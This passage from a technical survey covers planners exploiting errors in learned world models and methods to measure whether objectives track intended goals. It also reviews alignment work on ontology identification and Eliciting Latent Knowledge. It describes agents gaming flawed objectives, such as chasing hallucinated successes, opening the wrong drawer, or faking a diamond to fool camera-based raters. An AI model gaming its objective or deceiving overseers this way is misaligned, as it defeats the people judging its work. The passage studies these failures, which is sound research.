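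The proof compares two gradients, the directions in which a small change to the policy raises its return fastest in reality and in the model. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small change exists that raises one return and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change form the exploiting pair. If the gradients point the same way throughout the open set, all policies must have the same ranking in reality and in the model, which is one of the excluded cases.

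Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best. The theorem doesn't cover a finite list of policies, and the paper leaves open when such a list is safe.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A model with tiny errors counts as exploitable even if the only policies it ranks wrongly are almost equally good, and the theorem doesn't show that a planner would choose one of them. A designer needs to know how much worse the wrongly preferred policy is.

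### The safe horizon

The paper therefore also defines ε-exploitation, in which the model and reality must each prefer their own policy by more than ε. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that the agent cares about. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's return in the model differs from its real return by at most

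B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

For a reversal of more than ε in both directions, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. Since neither error can exceed B, no such reversal exists while B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps, while DreamerV3's effective horizon is about 333. To rule out reversals larger than a tenth of the maximum return, the model could misplace at most about 0.03% of the probability for any state and action.

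No formula that uses only ε and δ can give a tighter limit, because the largest reversal in one constructed environment reaches this limit. But in most environments the largest reversal is smaller. In the paper's two exploitable examples, with an effective horizon of 10, the formula ruled out only reversals larger than 8.79 and 8.52, while the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35.

The formula is even less informative for latent models such as LeWorldModel, whose predictor outputs a single vector. If that vector differs at all from the true next latent, the model has assigned all of the probability to the wrong outcome, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. In general, a less accurate model still needs a shorter horizon, but a designer has to find the right length by experiment.

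### Short horizons with re-planning

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, found little sign of exploitation in one experiment. Their planner takes a few plans from a trained policy, improves each with a gradient step through the world model, executes the first action of the best plan and then replans. They tested a Dreamer-based version with a 15-step horizon on a task in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. Predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs, with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning kept the model's errors from having much effect.

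The planner also evaluated the model only 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 for a CEM planner in the same tests, so it had few chances to find an overestimate. The agent averaged only 147 points on a task scored out of 1,000. A gap between predicted and actual returns might be larger where there is more reward to overestimate.

When the horizon is short, reaching a goal beyond it depends on a value estimate or a distance at the end of the plan, and both can be wrong. In another set of tests, Spieler and Behnke found that longer horizons and more gradient steps sometimes lowered performance, possibly because the model was inaccurate beyond the horizon it was trained on.

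### Using the model to judge proposals

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and actual latent distances to a subgoal as a planner kept optimizing its actions. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze using a three-level world model, in which the upper levels set subgoals for the lower ones. The planner improved its actions by following gradients for up to 90 steps. At 720 saved moments, the researchers executed the actions in the simulator and measured the squared latent distance to the current subgoal. This distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps and then stalled, ending at 23.4. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7. The test evaluates only the predictor, because the distance after execution is also measured in latent space and may not reflect progress through the maze.

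They then compared three sources of candidate actions, with eight candidates from each at 300 saved moments. The proposals came from a generator that had learned from recordings which actions lead from one state to another.

| Source of candidates | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking | Model picks the best of eight | Actual distance of the pick | Average overoptimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
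| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Random choice would find the best of eight candidates 12.5% of the time, so the model was no better than chance at ranking the results of its own search. The selection effect probably explains part of this. Every candidate from the gradient search already had a low predicted distance, so the remaining differences between their predictions were mostly error. The model's rankings were most accurate for recorded actions, but those actions were not chosen for the current subgoal, and even the best of them often led somewhere else.

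CriticJEPA therefore generates proposals, predicts the outcome of each and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. An optional step improves every proposal with a few gradient updates, and a penalty keeps the actions close to the original proposal:

C(a) + (λ/d) · ‖a − a_prop‖²

Here C is the predicted cost, a_prop is the proposal, d is the number of values in the action sequence and λ is 0.1.

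In the maze, the original gradient search succeeded in 67.6% of episodes. Executing a single proposal without checking it succeeded in 44.7%, choosing among many proposals in 78.7%, and adding five gradient updates in 89.1%, with about a twenty-sixth of the original computation. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of updates on one of the trained models, success rose from 84.0% with none to 94.7% with two, then fell to 90.7% with twenty.

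However, the generator can only propose behaviour that resembles the recordings. When the recordings cover the task well, the world model may not be needed. On a cube-moving task, a single proposal, unchecked by the world model, succeeded every time, while gradient search through the world model succeeded about half the time. These tests don't show how the method would handle a goal that requires a movement missing from the recordings. Each new world model also needs its own generator.

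### Staying near the recorded data

Sommer and Schilling use a simpler restriction in their planner, RP1, which clips every action to a fixed number of standard deviations of the demonstrated actions. RP1 is a network that repeatedly revises one plan. For TwoRoom goals 100 steps away, with the LeWorldModel backbone, it reached 99.3% using nine rollouts per decision, while CEM reached 73.0% using 9,000 rollouts and the same learned cost. The clipping may not explain the difference. RP1 also did much of its searching during training, against the same world model and cost, so a low rollout count during use doesn't mean that a planner has had few chances to exploit errors.

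Clipping also treats each action separately. Closing a gripper is an ordinary action, but the model may have no data on closing it around an unfamiliar object. A penalty on unusual latents considers the situation as well:

C(ẑ) + β · (distance from ẑ to the nearest recorded latent)

A larger β keeps the planner closer to the data but also makes it avoid useful situations that were never recorded. If the predictor pulls an unfamiliar rollout back towards familiar latents, as Berger and colleagues observed, the rollout isn't penalised. Penalising unfamiliar combinations of state and action would catch some of these cases at the step where the rollout leaves the data.

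### Penalising doubtful predictions

Pessimistic methods lower the score of plans that the model is unsure about. MOReL, a 2020 method that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes, goes furthest. It changes the model so that uncertain transitions lead to a state the agent can never leave. A milder version trains several value networks and subtracts a penalty where they disagree. Spieler and Behnke calculate the uncertainty as

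u = (average of the predicted values) × (their standard deviation)

and subtract 0.01 · u at each step of the plan. They tested this penalty on trained TD-MPC2 agents and on BMPC, a variant whose policy learns to imitate the planner. Each benchmark has eight tasks. The last row leaves out one HumanoidBench task, Reach, whose scores run into the thousands.

| Average score | TD-MPC2 | With penalty | BMPC | With penalty |
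|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| HumanoidBench | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |
| HumanoidBench without Reach | 150 | 133 | 289 | 370 |

TD-MPC2's large drop in score on HumanoidBench comes almost entirely from Reach, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. This may be because the penalty grows with the square of the standard deviation. If the networks predict a value of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the penalty is 5, or 5% of the value. If all rewards are ten times larger, the value is 1,000 and the standard deviation 50, so the penalty is 500, or half the value. The same penalty strength can therefore be mild on one task and far too strong on another. With Reach excluded, the penalty still slightly hurt TD-MPC2 but helped BMPC. An ensemble penalty also does not help when all the networks make the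 same mistake.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, apply pessimism to generated video. They improved a robot policy that follows written instructions by letting it practise in a video world model, where a separate reward model judged the generated frames. They point to earlier work in which impossible events in such videos misled the policy. To detect these events, they generated clips from recorded actions, compared them with the real frames and trained a network to predict the mismatch H, from 0 to 1, without seeing the real frames. The reward R then becomes

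R̂ = (1 − αH) · R

On 50 human-labelled clips, the network gave a flawed clip a higher H than a sound one about 94% of the time. An image-quality score did worse than chance, so a sharp picture doesn't indicate a correct prediction.

The next table gives success rates on three groups of simulated tasks, with α = 0.3.

| Task group | Before practice | Practice without the penalty | Practice with the penalty |
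|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |

Practice in the flawed video model helped considerably even without the penalty, though the impossible events reduced the benefit. With α = 1, success on the Goal tasks rose to 66.2%, but finding the right penalty strength for each group of tasks took test runs. On a real robot, the full method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for its closest competitor, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

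With α = 0.3, the penalty is also too weak to remove the incentive to exploit hallucinated successes. A completely hallucinated success still earns 70% of the reward for an accurately predicted one, while an accurately predicted failure earns 0.

### Choosing a limit

| Limit | What it restrains | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon with re-planning | Errors that build up over long rollouts | Distant goals depend on a value estimate or distance that may be wrong |
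| Ensemble penalty | Plans on which the networks disagree | Extra networks, a strength to tune for each task, and no protection from shared errors |
| Penalty on unusual latents | Imagined situations far from the data | Avoids useful new situations and misses rollouts that only look familiar |
| Clipping actions | Extreme actions | Allows ordinary actions in situations where the model is wrong |
| Learned proposals | Plans unlike any recording | Little chance of finding behaviour better than what the recordings contain |

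Designers can combine these limits, as CriticJEPA does by using proposals and penalizing changes to them. All of the limits work by keeping the agent close to situations the model was trained on, so they offer little protection from an objective that scores those situations incorrectly. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, about one in seven proposals drawn from the starting policy would open the wrong drawer, and a judge that barely distinguished the two drawers would often choose one of those proposals.

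## Testing whether the objective tracks what was intended

A task success rate reflects faults in the encoder, the cost, the predictor and the search together, so it is a poor first test of whether an objective scores situations correctly. The tests below introduce these parts gradually and measure task success last.

### Score real states whose merit is known

One way to test an objective is to encode frames of situations whose true merit is known and have the objective score them. This involves no predictor or planner, so a bad ranking can only come from the encoder or the cost. In TwoRoom, the true merit is the length of the shortest path to the goal, which *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) calculates with the A* search algorithm. In other simulators, it can be the physical distance from the desired arrangement. For each task, You et al. took 10,000 frames and scored every ordered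 pair, about 100 million in total.

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which suits CEM because both use only the order of the scores. Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out that it also allows comparisons between encoders, even when their costs are on different scales.

Engineers should calculate the correlation between latent and true distance separately for each band of true distances. In Singh's TwoRoom model, the ordinary correlation was 0.43 over all pairs, but it was 0.67 for pairs less than 20 units apart, 0.18 for pairs 20 to 40 units apart, and at most 0.12 in each of the next four bands. The bands should be equally wide, because a correlation shrinks when the true distances within a band hardly vary.

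Outside a simulator, a person can often tell which of two frames is closer to the goal, and the engineer can count how often the objective ranks them the same way. *Beyond a single latent space* reports this kind of ordering accuracy for Push-T, using the simulator to determine the correct order and excluding exact ties.

### Compare reward functions with EPIC

For a reward head, the true merit of a step is its true reward. A plain correlation between predicted and true rewards can mislead, because reward functions with very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, and neither does potential-based shaping, which SLOPE uses. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that is zero between such functions and can be computed without training a policy.

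EPIC first converts each reward function R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The terms in the expectation subtract the same amount, provided that S and S′ come from the same distribution, so the shaping disappears. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance:

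D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance D between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites. In the original experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true reward predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in new environments.

Computing the standard form requires rewards for jumps between unrelated states, such as a block that is on the table at one step and inside a closed drawer at the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward function is inaccurate on these jumps because it was never trained on them. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. For example, adding the same huge rewards to a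 reward function and its negative, on transitions that can never occur, makes the two almost identical on average, but the best policy for one is still the worst for the other.

Impossible transitions matter less for a head that scores only the latent state reached. EPIC's standard form of such a head is its score minus the average score, so if the true reward also depends only on the state reached, the EPIC distance is determined by the ordinary correlation between the two. But the true reward is defined on physical situations, so an imagined latent has no correct score unless a simulator has run the same actions. EPIC also averages over whichever states the engineer sampled. A head that is wrong about one state in a thousand can have a distance near zero, and a planner that tries thousands of candidates may still find that state.

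### Compare pairs that differ in one thing

A high correlation can have the wrong cause. For example, the arm may have always hovered over the bin after a success. To check for this, an engineer can stage two pairs of images. The first pair differs only in the intended quantity, such as whether the block is in the bin or hanging over the rim. The second differs only in something irrelevant, such as the arm's pose. The score should change much more within the first pair than within the second.

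*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) trains LeWorldModel on a scene where the agent has to move a red ball to a target without hitting a white ball that bounces around by itself. The latent distance between random frames had a correlation of 0.40 with how far the white ball had moved and −0.0008 with how far the red ball had moved. Planning succeeded in 1.1% of attempts.

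Zhu and colleagues use the term "physical representation laziness" for latents that don't collapse, and so keep the Gaussian penalty low, but fail to represent something the task depends on. When they added a small network during training that had to recover both balls' positions from the latent, the red ball's correlation rose to 0.43 and the success rate rose to 92.4%.

A correlation near zero shows that the cost function barely depends on the red ball, but the latent may still encode the ball's position. Checking this requires a probe. If even a flexible probe can't recover the position, the case resembles SLIM, and changing the cost function can't help because any cost function would be computed from the same latent.

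Low correlation over all pairs doesn't always predict failure either. Zhu and colleagues measured correlations of only 0.010 on Reacher and 0.020 on the cube task for ordinary LeWorldModel, which still succeeded in 84.8% and 66.4% of attempts. The goals were within 25 steps, so the cost only had to be accurate for nearby states.

Matched pairs can also test whether latent distance reflects obstacles. On one of Singh's checkpoints, two positions on opposite sides of the wall were 1.79 times as far apart in latent space as two equally distant positions in the same room. On the checkpoint used in his wall test described earlier, the wall did not increase latent distance. The result can differ between trained models, so an engineer should repeat the test after retraining.

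### Change the layout, the camera and the background

The next test changes the lighting, the camera angle or the colour of the table while keeping the situation the same. The ranking should not change, but LeWorldModel's collapse on Push-T after a change of background colour suggests that it often will. A further test moves the walls or furniture, which changes the correct ranking. An objective that fits only the old floor plan will fail this test.

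Singh ran into the problem of changed appearance by accident. To save time, he measured planning in a simplified 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom. The copy kept the rooms, wall, door and red dot, but its border was slightly different and its door was narrower and higher. The agent did worse than random actions, and he spent three training runs looking for a fault in the model. A linear probe did not reveal the problem because he evaluated it on real frames, where it explained 99% of the variation in position.

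He then measured how far each test frame's latent was from the nearest training latent. The median was 61.03 for the simplified copy and 0.01 for the real environment, while neighbouring training latents were typically 2.43 apart. His evaluation software now does not report a success rate when this distance is above 1. The check takes almost no compute, but passing it doesn't prove that the scores are right, because an encoder that drops colour will give a blue block the same latent as a red one.

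### Compare scores on encoded and imagined latents

The next test runs the predictor along recorded actions and uses the objective to score both each predicted latent and the encoding of the frame the camera recorded at that moment. Comparing these scores is more useful than measuring the distance between the two latents, because a large prediction error can be harmless and a small one can ruin the plan.

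Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, demonstrated this in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are distractions. Decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE) averages the squared error over H predicted steps and weights each number j by its importance:

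DRPE = E[ (1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)² ]

The weight wⱼ is proportional to how much the best achievable return changes when only number j changes, so it is 0 for the distractions. Total error weights all twelve numbers equally.

They added noise to 48 copies of the true rules and also trained seven ordinary models. Across all 55, the rank correlation with planning success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE. Two models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152, but the one with all its added noise in the distractions succeeded 97% of the time and the other 37%. Relevance also depended on the task. Noise in a colour bit did no harm until a second task used that bit to mark which of two goals was safe, and success then fell to 82%.

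The strong correlation comes from the artificially noisy models. DRPE did not properly rank the seven trained models, and the one with the lowest DRPE succeeded only 4% of the time. Averages can also hide a single decisive error. One model was trained on random play, which rarely included picking up the key, so it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key" at the moment of pickup, when the true value was 1. The door never opened in its imagined rollouts, and the agent never reached the goal.

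Estimating the weights from data failed even in this grid world, and a latent's numbers can't be weighted by hand because they have no labels. Comparing the objective's scores avoids the need for weights, since the objective already determines which latent errors affect the plan. Decisive moments, such as a gripper closing on a block, are worth comparing separately.

Imagined latents can look far worse than encoded ones because of a software fault, which is worth ruling out before attributing the gap to the predictor. One of Singh's models had a loss of 4.60 in evaluation mode and 0.015 in training mode on the same held-out clips. In evaluation mode, a batch normalisation layer was rescaling the latents using stored averages that were out of date. Recomputing the averages fixed the gap without changing any weights.

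Recorded actions are also an easy test of the objective. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that the distance to the goal can fall steadily along a demonstration even when the objective doesn't prefer the demonstrator's actions to random ones.

### Replace the predictor with the simulator

A planner has to rank actions that are not in the recorded data. Researchers can test this ranking by drawing a few hundred candidate plans from the same starting point and getting their actual outcomes from the simulator, as You and colleagues did for their exact predictions. The objective then scores each plan twice, once using its predicted outcome and once using its actual outcome.

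Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, give a bound that explains what this separates. Let c be a plan's true cost and ĉ its latent distance to the goal. Suppose the encoder stretches true distances by a factor between μ and L, and the final imagined latent is off by at most ε. Then

μc − ε ≤ ĉ ≤ Lc + ε

With μ = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.5, a plan with a true cost of 1 is certain to rank ahead only of plans with a true cost above 3. Using actual outcomes sets ε to 0 and lowers that threshold to 2. The remaining gap between 1 and 2 comes from the encoder's uneven stretching.

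Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, ran this test on LeWorldModel with 64 starting points per task and 300 plans for each. On Reacher, the rank correlation between the latent cost and the true outcome was 0.464 when the cost was computed on predicted outcomes and 0.975 when it was computed on actual ones. On Push-T, the correlations were 0.193 and 0.631. The encoder and cost therefore ranked plans almost perfectly on Reacher, and the predictor caused most of the ranking errors. Only about three or four of the 30 best plans by predicted outcome were among the 30 best by actual outcome, roughly what random choice would give.

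On the cube task, the correlation was near zero even with actual outcomes, for all five kinds of world model tested. That suggests the goal cost is at fault. But *IMWM* (2026), which also used exact dynamics on a cube task, concludes that the ranking is sound and the search fails to find good plans. In 77% of planning rounds, at least one of 300 candidates reached the goal, and the latent cost ranked a successful candidate first in 95.6% of those rounds.

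The two results can both be true. A cost may give the goal the lowest score and still rank the failed plans at random. CEM needs a meaningful ranking of failed plans when no candidate succeeds, which is normal for a distant goal. An engineer should therefore report both the rank of the best successful plan and the correlation over all plans.

The test also needs plans with different outcomes. Strohm and colleagues got a correlation of 0.84 for their repaired model on easy SLIM scenes and only 0.12 on medium ones, but the random plans on the medium scenes moved the object by a median of 2.6 pixels, so their outcomes barely differed. Wang, Zuo and colleagues couldn't use their correlation on the cube task because most random plans never touched the cube. They also found that LeWorldModel's correlation on Push-T fell from 0.40 in the first round of CEM to 0.04 among the final candidates, which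 may have been almost equally good.

The true cost needs to be defined as carefully as the objective. For Push-T, Wang, Zuo and colleagues included the pusher's position and speed in the true cost along with the block's pose, so a high correlation with that cost doesn't show that the objective tracks the block.

### Measure task success last

A good ranking doesn't guarantee success. Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained two modified versions of LeWorldModel and tested them on Push-T. One had a correlation of 0.420 and succeeded in 64.0% of attempts, while the other had a correlation of 0.412 and succeeded in 92.7%. Min and colleagues improved some of their offline measures in 72 training runs, but confirmed no gain in success over ordinary training of the same length.

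Success rates depend heavily on how the experimenter sets the goals. When Singh reproduced LeWorldModel's results on TwoRoom, the released weights reached 84% of goals set 25 steps ahead in fifty recordings. When he replaced those goals with the target the scripted policy had been heading for, success dropped to 8%, although the agent had three times as many steps. Only the 25-step goals, which the released configuration file specifies, reproduced the published figure of about 87%. The LeWorldModel paper's appendix describes goals 100 frames ahead. No recording is longer than 101 frames, so these goals exist only in recordings that ran to the limit, and the scripted policy had reached its own target in 1.5% of those.

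A success rate also needs a baseline. In Wang, Zuo and colleagues' comparison, random actions succeed 2% of the time on Push-T and 48% of the time on the cube task, so LeWorldModel's 74% on the cube task is much less impressive than it looks.

The result of even a careful experiment can hold for only one trained model. Singh paired 110 goals in the agent's own room with 110 equally distant goals across the wall, and published his plan before running the test. The success rate was 39 points higher for goals in the same room. After he corrected how the planner supplied actions to the model, the gap fell to 13 points. On a better-trained checkpoint it was −6 points, which could be chance. However, that checkpoint reached so few goals that the test might have missed a real difference.

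Looking at individual failures can reveal errors that the overall score doesn't show. One of Singh's early runs scored 46% and passed every automatic check. He became suspicious because 22 of the 27 failed attempts had ended farther from the goal than they started, and he found that he had been giving the model wrongly scaled actions.

### Symptoms, causes and deciding tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
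|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches near goals and wanders on far ones | The cost levels off with distance | Rank correlation on real states, by distance band |
| Moving the object barely changes the score, but a probe can find it | The cost gives the object too little weight | Rescore the same pairs with a cost built on the probe |
| Moving the object barely changes the score, and no probe can find it | The encoder omits the object | Retrain the encoder, then probe again |
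| The arm copies the photograph and leaves the block | A nuisance outweighs the goal | Pairs that differ only in the arm or only in the block |
| Success collapses after a change of camera or colour | The encoder is outside its training data, or it mixes appearance with position | Distance to the nearest training latent, then rescore the same situations |
| Scores are right on camera frames and wrong on imagined latents | Prediction errors, or a head trained only on encoded frames | Score both along recorded actions, then refit the head on imagined latents |
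| Plans rank badly even with actual outcomes | The encoder or the cost | Run the candidates in the simulator, then probe the encoded outcomes |
| Successful plans rank first, but few candidates succeed | The search, or a cost that gives no direction among failures | Correlation over the failed plans, with actual outcomes |
| The success rate and one kind of failure rise together | The objective rewards something that resembles success | Compare successes with each kind of failure separately |
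| Success is high, and random actions do nearly as well | The test is too easy | Harder goals, with random actions as a baseline |

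## What these systems show about the ontology identification problem

AI alignment researchers described the ontology identification problem years before engineers had to write objectives over 192 unlabelled numbers, and they studied it mostly through thought experiments. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, observed that it wasn't yet a practical problem, because programmers either fixed an agent's representation by hand or stayed in control while it learned. Learned world models have made it a practical problem. Pärnpuu also argued that the name covers several different problems, and the engineering results support this.

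### The diamond maximiser

The standard example comes from Arbital, a reference website that Eliezer Yudkowsky started. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond has a crisp definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four others, so the example avoids hard questions about human values. The goal is still difficult to write. The designer may not know what the universe ultimately consists of, and therefore what a carbon atom is. Even a designer who knows exactly what diamond is may have no way to find it in the agent's model of the world.

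The second difficulty arises with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that could be generating its sensory inputs. One of these programs may contain a detailed model of a world with diamonds. But the designer understands only the inputs the program predicts, and has no general rule for finding the diamonds in the rest of the program. If the goal were defined on the inputs, the agent could satisfy it by holding pictures of diamonds up to its webcam.

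Suppose the designer instead restricts the agent to models made of classical atoms, where the number 6 marks a carbon atom and a list gives the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is then easy to write as a count of the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. But real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, which this agent can't represent directly. Its best explanation of a quantum experiment would be a giant computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamond in the imagined world that contains the computer, and it's unclear what it would do in the real world.

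Arbital calls the missing step utility rebinding, which means redefining "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons" when the model changes. Even a good rule for this would not settle cases that the old goal didn't cover, such as whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Arbital also predicts that the problem will appear long before an agent discovers new physics, because learning a more efficient way to represent diamond would be enough to cause it.

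Arbital suggests several ways to locate the goal in a model that designers can search. The agent could look for whatever causes a set of labelled pictures of diamonds, or for objects with the right structure, and ask its programmers when several candidates fit. A reward head that learns from labelled frames is a rough version of the first method.

A commenter on the page objected that the difficulty comes from the toy example, which leads people to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it. An agent that learned the meaning of a word from its perceptions could presumably learn it again after its model of physics changed. Working systems support part of this objection. Reward heads, goal latents and vision-language models are connected to the goal through labels, pictures or captions, without a hand-written definition of a block. The commenter still thought that getting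 agents to care about things in the world was a real problem.

### Translating a goal from an old model to a new one

For small models, a method of rebinding exists. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces an old model with a better one after its designer has assigned a utility U to each state of the old model. Each model has a finite list of hidden states, a table of transitions for each action, and a table of what the agent observes in each state. His method finds a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s′ is then the average

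U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · U(s), summed over the old states s

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the opposite direction and requires that each model can simulate the other. If you translate a new state into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back, you should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the predicted observations should agree. He adjusts both maps step by step to minimize the total mismatch.

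His test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four positions. It wants to be at the right end and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the new second and fourth positions with the old second and third. It sends the new middle position to the old second or third with about equal probability. The right end therefore has utility 1 and every other position has 0, as most people would expect.

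The translation would be less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the second position. The same map would give that position a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. The old model doesn't determine whether the middle position satisfies that goal, which is a small-scale version of the carbon-14 question.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. It also requires an old model that the designer understood, which LeWorldModel never had because its latent code was unfamiliar from the start. But engineers use a related idea when they re-encode a goal photograph after the encoder changes. The photograph connects the old code to the new one because both versions of the encoder can encode it.

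### The pointers problem

The designer's own concepts also belong to a model. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth points out that people care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from sense data. These are latent variables in a person's model of the world, but people care about their actual values. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is happy wants this to be true, not just to believe it.

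A variable in a person's model may not correspond to anything. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it's unclear what a machine trying to help should do. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. A machine that adopts the person's model may predict poorly, but the things the person cares about may not be defined in a better model.

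The problem also arises when people are asked to compare outcomes. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but the person ranks a world lower only when the pictures show mass graves, often in photographs of news reports. The AI may then conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. Wentworth still expects some concepts to have real counterparts. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice it.

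### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies the case where the counterpart exists and the machine's model represents it, but people can't tell from the outside what happened. Its example is SmartVault, a building full of cameras and machinery that protects a diamond. A planner runs the building, using a predictor of camera footage to choose the actions whose predicted video people would rate most highly. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake scores as well as one that keeps it safe, but the predictor probably has to represent the swap somewhere to predict the video correctly.

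The proposed remedy is a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" It is trained on people's answers for simple cases where they can be sure. A reward head that learns from human labels is a reporter that answers only one question.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training:

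- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, this reporter searches for the diamond and checks whether its location is inside the vault.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

People judged the training cases correctly, so both reporters give the same answers on them and have the same loss. Their answers differ when a plan is too complicated for people to follow. After an undetectable swap, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is there. If people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it copies the mistake.

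The same concern applies to belief-based rewards, because they remove the incentive to fake observations only if the function that reads the agent's inferred state works like the direct translator.

Better labels rule out some bad reporters but not all. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person plan a trick and label the result, so that the label records something an ordinary observer would miss. This penalises a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that checks for every trick a human could have thought of would still fit the labels while missing tricks that no human could think of.

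Other proposals add a training penalty or reward meant to favour the direct translator. One would reward reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers vary, but they still contain only what a person could have concluded.

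Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, rejecting a method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails. They don't claim that ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and say it isn't obvious which reporter it would find. Later work has studied this question in real networks. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) uses probes to search a language model's activations for patterns that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false.

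### Representation, reference and stability

These thought experiments combine three ways for a goal to fail, and engineers can now test for each separately. Representation fails when the model does not represent the intended thing at all. Reference fails when the model represents it but the objective responds to something else. Stability fails when the objective starts out right but stops working once the model changes or a planner searches for its mistakes.

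The thought experiments mostly take for granted that a model represents the variables its goal depends on. SmartVault's predictor represents the theft, and the diamond maximiser has all the computing power it needs. In practice, models trained only to predict often do represent these variables. In TwoRoom, for example, linear probes explained more than 99.7% of the variation in the dot's position. But LeWorldModel lost nearly all trace of the small disc in the SLIM pushing tasks. A probe can easily detect this failure if someone thinks to check the quantity and can label it.

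Singh raised his TwoRoom planner's success on far goals to 98% by replacing only the cost, so the planner originally failed because its cost did not correctly refer to the intended objective in the latent representation. This is a small instance of Arbital's "unknown representation" problem, and it was easy to solve in an environment with only a dot and two rooms.

It's harder to establish what an objective refers to when the training data don't separate the goal from something that always accompanies it. For example, CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level without the coin, and policies that learned from Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials on a real robot. In both cases the objective or policy fitted most of the evidence but was directed at something else, which is what Christiano and colleagues worry about. However, a person watching could see that the wrong drawer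 had opened, so the problem could be fixed with a better comparison. Published tests of latent objectives appear to use only goals that a person or a simulator can check, so they can't show whether a reward head works like a direct translator or a human simulator.

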